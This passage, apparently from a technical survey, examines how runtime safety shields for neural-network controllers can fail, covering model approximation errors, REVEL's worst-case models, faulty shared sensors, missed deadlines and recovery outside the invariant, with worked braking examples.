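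The trained networks averaged 0.40 seconds between updates on a pendulum, 0.31 on a cart and pole, and 0.28 on a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. A classical method, which picks the longest interval over which a linear model predicts enough progress towards rest, averaged 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08 seconds respectively. When Haroon and colleagues ran the regulator at a fixed interval equal to the network's average, it failed within a few seconds on all three machines. The networks could average such long intervals because they updated often when the machine was in difficulty and rarely when it was near rest.

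The proof covers much less than the experiments do. It shows that an energy-like function does not increase while the regulator acts for one shortest interval, assuming the linear model and a command within the motor's limits. It does not show that these conditions always hold when the regulator takes over from the network, because the test limits the pendulum's predicted angle but not its speed. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, even the regulator's own condition fails at the shortest interval. The network there averaged 0.30 seconds between updates with an override rate of 0%, so the good result reflects the network more than the shield.

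### When the model is wrong

Zhu and colleagues predict the next state with Euler's method, which assumes that the vehicle keeps its initial speed for the whole step. The method therefore overestimates the distance a braking vehicle travels in each step by bT²/2, or 2.5 cm. Braking leaves the margin unchanged in the exact model but reduces it by 2.5 cm per step in Euler's model, so the set m ≥ 0 is invariant only in the exact model. A stop from 10 m/s takes 20 steps, over which the errors add up to half a metre, so a verifier that used Euler's method would require 10.5 m of room instead of 10 m.

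That error only makes the shield more cautious, but when the vehicle speeds up, the same method underestimates the distance travelled. At 2 m/s², the error is aT²/2, or 1 cm. If the margin is 1.41 m at 10 m/s, the predicted margin after the step is 0.6 cm, but the true margin is −0.4 cm. The vehicle then touches the wall at 0.2 m/s. This is harmless in itself, but the induction has failed, and the error may be much larger on another machine. Zhu and colleagues warn that Euler's method can be poor for highly nonlinear dynamics and point to more precise formulas.

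A more precise formula still omits effects missing from the equations, such as wind or a worn brake. The model's bounded disturbance is meant to cover these, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the designer can estimate tight bounds during operation by fitting a normal distribution. But a normal distribution has no bounds. If the designer sets the limits at three standard deviations, a single disturbance exceeds them on 0.27% of steps, or about once every four seconds at 100 steps per second.

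### REVEL: testing every possible next state

The general repair is to test every possible next state against the invariant, as Anderson and colleagues do in REVEL, their method for safe training. It needs a worst-case model P#, which takes a state s and an action a and returns a set that is certain to contain the next state. The monitor then consists of one condition, in which φ is the program's invariant:

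```
if P#(s, network(s)) ⊆ φ, return network(s)
otherwise, return program(s)
```

The verifier has to compute φ with the same P#, so that the program also stays in φ whatever the error is.

Anderson and colleagues built P# by hand for each machine from its physics. Where the equations contain a sine, for example, they bounded it above and below with piecewise linear functions, so the predicted set includes the approximation error.

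Loose error bounds increase the stopping distance the program needs. For accelerations between −5 and 5 m/s², the error in the vehicle's distance under Euler's method is at most 2.5 cm per step. If P# allows 2.5 cm either way for every action, each step of braking can appear to lose 5 cm of margin, half from Euler's method and half from the allowance. The program then needs 11 m instead of 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. If the allowance depends on the action, as the true error aT²/2 does, the extra metre disappears.

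The experiments compared REVEL with two unshielded learning algorithms. DDPG received a penalty for each violation, and CPO (constrained policy optimization) is designed to limit violations on average. The table gives the average number of violations per training run and the time REVEL spent updating its program and invariant.

| Task | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | REVEL's shield updates (minutes) |
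|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | 0 | 3.6 | 89 |
| Road with speed limit | 0 | 0 | 157 |
| Road, two dimensions | 113.4 | 70.8 | 325 |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 213 |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 | 425 |
| Obstacle off the route | 12.4 | 1.0 | 464 |
| Obstacle on the route | 96.0 | 118.6 | 361 |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 2 |
| Following a car | 4.0 | 673 | 1 |
| Lap around an obstacle | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 265 |

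The results list no violation count for REVEL because it is proven to have none. Anderson (2023), in *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning*, adds that each proof covers only a fixed number of steps. The safety did not reduce performance much, since REVEL did about as well as DDPG or better on seven of the ten tasks. It did lengthen training, and shield updates took up most of the training time on all but the two simplest safety properties.

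The car-following task shows how updating the shield can delay an override without making it too late. The car has to stay as close as possible to the one in front. In the example runs, the DDPG and CPO networks braked too late and crashed. A version of REVEL that kept its first, hand-written program braked earliest. With updates, REVEL closed the gap faster and braked later than that version, and still didn't crash.

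All this depends on P# being right. If the tyres have less grip than P# allows for, the next state can fall outside the predicted set, and REVEL does not revise P# as it learns. Spice, a later method that Anderson describes, learns the model from data instead, but guarantees safety only with high probability. A simple safeguard for either method is to compare each measured state with the set that the shield predicted one step earlier. A state outside that set indicates an error in the model or the sensors, perhaps while there is still room to stop.

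Jäger and colleagues had to lengthen their shield's prediction because their proofs leave out wheel slip and the time the motors take to respond. In a simulator with wheel slip, noisy sensors and only one position reading per second, a one-step prediction let the delivery robot stray almost 3.3 m from its path, well over the 1 m limit. With ten steps, the greatest distance was 0.81 m on a circular track and 0.89 m on a winding one, but the real robot broke the limit with the same setting. The reliability of a prediction length tuned in simulation depends on the simulator's accuracy. Jäger and colleagues suggest putting slip, delay and acceleration limits into the verified model, which could replace the tuning with a proved bound.

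### Faulty sensing shared by the network and the shield

Even an exact model gives the wrong answer if it starts from the wrong state. Suppose the speed sensor reads 10% low. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s appears to move at 9 m/s and to need 8.1 m to stop instead of 10 m. At 9.4 m from the wall, the shield calculates a margin of 1.3 m and lets the network accelerate at 2 m/s² for another step, although the true margin is already −0.6 m. The program takes over at the next step, but the vehicle hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

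The network usually relies on the same sensors. An error that makes the road look clear to the shield also makes it look clear to the network, which is then more likely to propose the action the shield will fail to catch. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Wang and colleagues warn of it in systems that use one learned model both to choose actions and to evaluate them. They also describe a hypothetical robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle. Its model predicts a clear path, its planner takes that path, and the delay in carrying out commands leaves too little time to stop.

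If the designer knows how large a measurement error can be, the shield can start its prediction from a set of possible states, as Musau and colleagues do. When a sensor that may read 10% low shows 10 m/s, the true speed could be 11.1 m/s, and the vehicle would then need 12.3 m to stop. This approach accounts for an inaccurate speed, but not for an obstacle that the sensors miss. A second sensor helps detect such an obstacle only if it fails under different conditions, since fog, for example, blinds two identical cameras at once.

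Some errors come from the calculation rather than the sensor. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) design shields that calculate speed from the last two positions and acceleration from the last three. In their model, where time advances in whole steps, this speed is correct by definition. On a real vehicle, it is the average speed over the past step, which is 0.1 m/s too low if the vehicle is accelerating at 2 m/s². At 10 m/s, that error makes the calculated stopping distance 20 cm too short.

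According to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), a *Simplex* safety argument must therefore cover not only the two controllers but also shared sensors, power, processors, communication and timing, and must show that the decision module detects hazards early enough. The paper gives the example of a vehicle driving from dry asphalt onto a slippery patch. Suppose the patch reduces the program's braking from 5 to 2.5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the shield would have to detect the change at least 20 m from the wall. If it detected the change only when the program began braking 11 m away, the vehicle would hit the wall at 6.7 m/s.

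### Missed deadlines

Tests that use a precomputed invariant are fast because the designer does the difficult computation in advance. On the fifteen systems of Zhu and colleagues, the median overhead was 5.23% and the highest 21.31%. These figures are averages over whole runs, so they show that the shield adds little overhead overall, but individual checks could still finish late.

Jäger and colleagues report decision times of 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst over 81,749 decisions, which is a little more than an hour of driving at one decision every 50 ms. The longest decision took nearly 150 times the average, and they have not yet explained the gap. A decision could also take longer than the worst one in that hour. The fast checks required about 100 minutes of computation per program before the robot drove.

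Musau and colleagues compute reachable sets while the car is driving, so they have limited time. Their algorithm first covers the prediction with about ten coarse boxes, then repeats the calculation with time steps half as long and tighter boxes. It uses only completed passes, because the boxes missing from an unfinished pass might be the ones that touch an obstacle. Before each pass, the algorithm assumes that it will take about twice as long as the last one, and stops if there isn't enough time left. A complete coarse pass is safe to rely on, since at worst it raises a false alarm that a finer pass would have removed. The car runs ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a task gets the processor, and Musau and colleagues accepted an occasional missed deadline in return for tighter boxes.

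If the test does not finish in time, the shield should treat it as failed and send the program's action or, in Black-Box Simplex, the next stored command.

Neither fallback helps if the whole computer stalls and sends nothing. The motor may keep carrying out the last command. If that command was to accelerate at 2 m/s², one missed step doubles the time spent accelerating, and the margin needed at 10 m/s rises from 1.414 to 2.856 m. A designer can reserve enough margin for the longest possible stall or fit the actuators with a timer that applies the brakes when no new command arrives. The timer's response has to be safe from every state in the invariant. Braking meets this requirement for this vehicle, but stopping the motors would not meet it for a drone, because the drone would fall.

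### Once the state is outside the invariant

If an assumption fails badly enough, the machine leaves the invariant. The program may still recover, but the proof no longer guarantees it. If the machine returns to the invariant before reaching an unsafe state and the assumptions hold again, the guarantee resumes.

The one-step rule can make things worse while the state is outside the invariant. The vehicle in the earlier example is 9.99 m from the wall at 10.2 m/s, with a margin of about −0.41 m. Suppose its network now proposes braking at 6 m/s², which would stop the vehicle in 8.67 m, short of the wall. One step of that braking raises the margin only to about −0.22 m, so the predicted state is still outside the invariant and the rule rejects the action. The program brakes at only 5 m/s² instead, which leaves the margin at −0.41 m. This repeats at every step until the vehicle hits the wall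 at about 2 m/s.

Outside the invariant, it would be better to predict the result of both actions and send the one that leads to the larger margin or, for other machines, the lower value of the barrier function E. In the example, this would let the network stop the vehicle. This rule is only a heuristic, because a lower E after one step does not guarantee a safer state later.

In the pedestrian tests by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, the car also occasionally reached a state for which the shield's table listed no safe action, because the grid only approximates the car's motion. No violation followed. The researchers had deliberately modeled the car with weaker brakes and stronger acceleration than it really had, so it probably had more room than the table allowed for.
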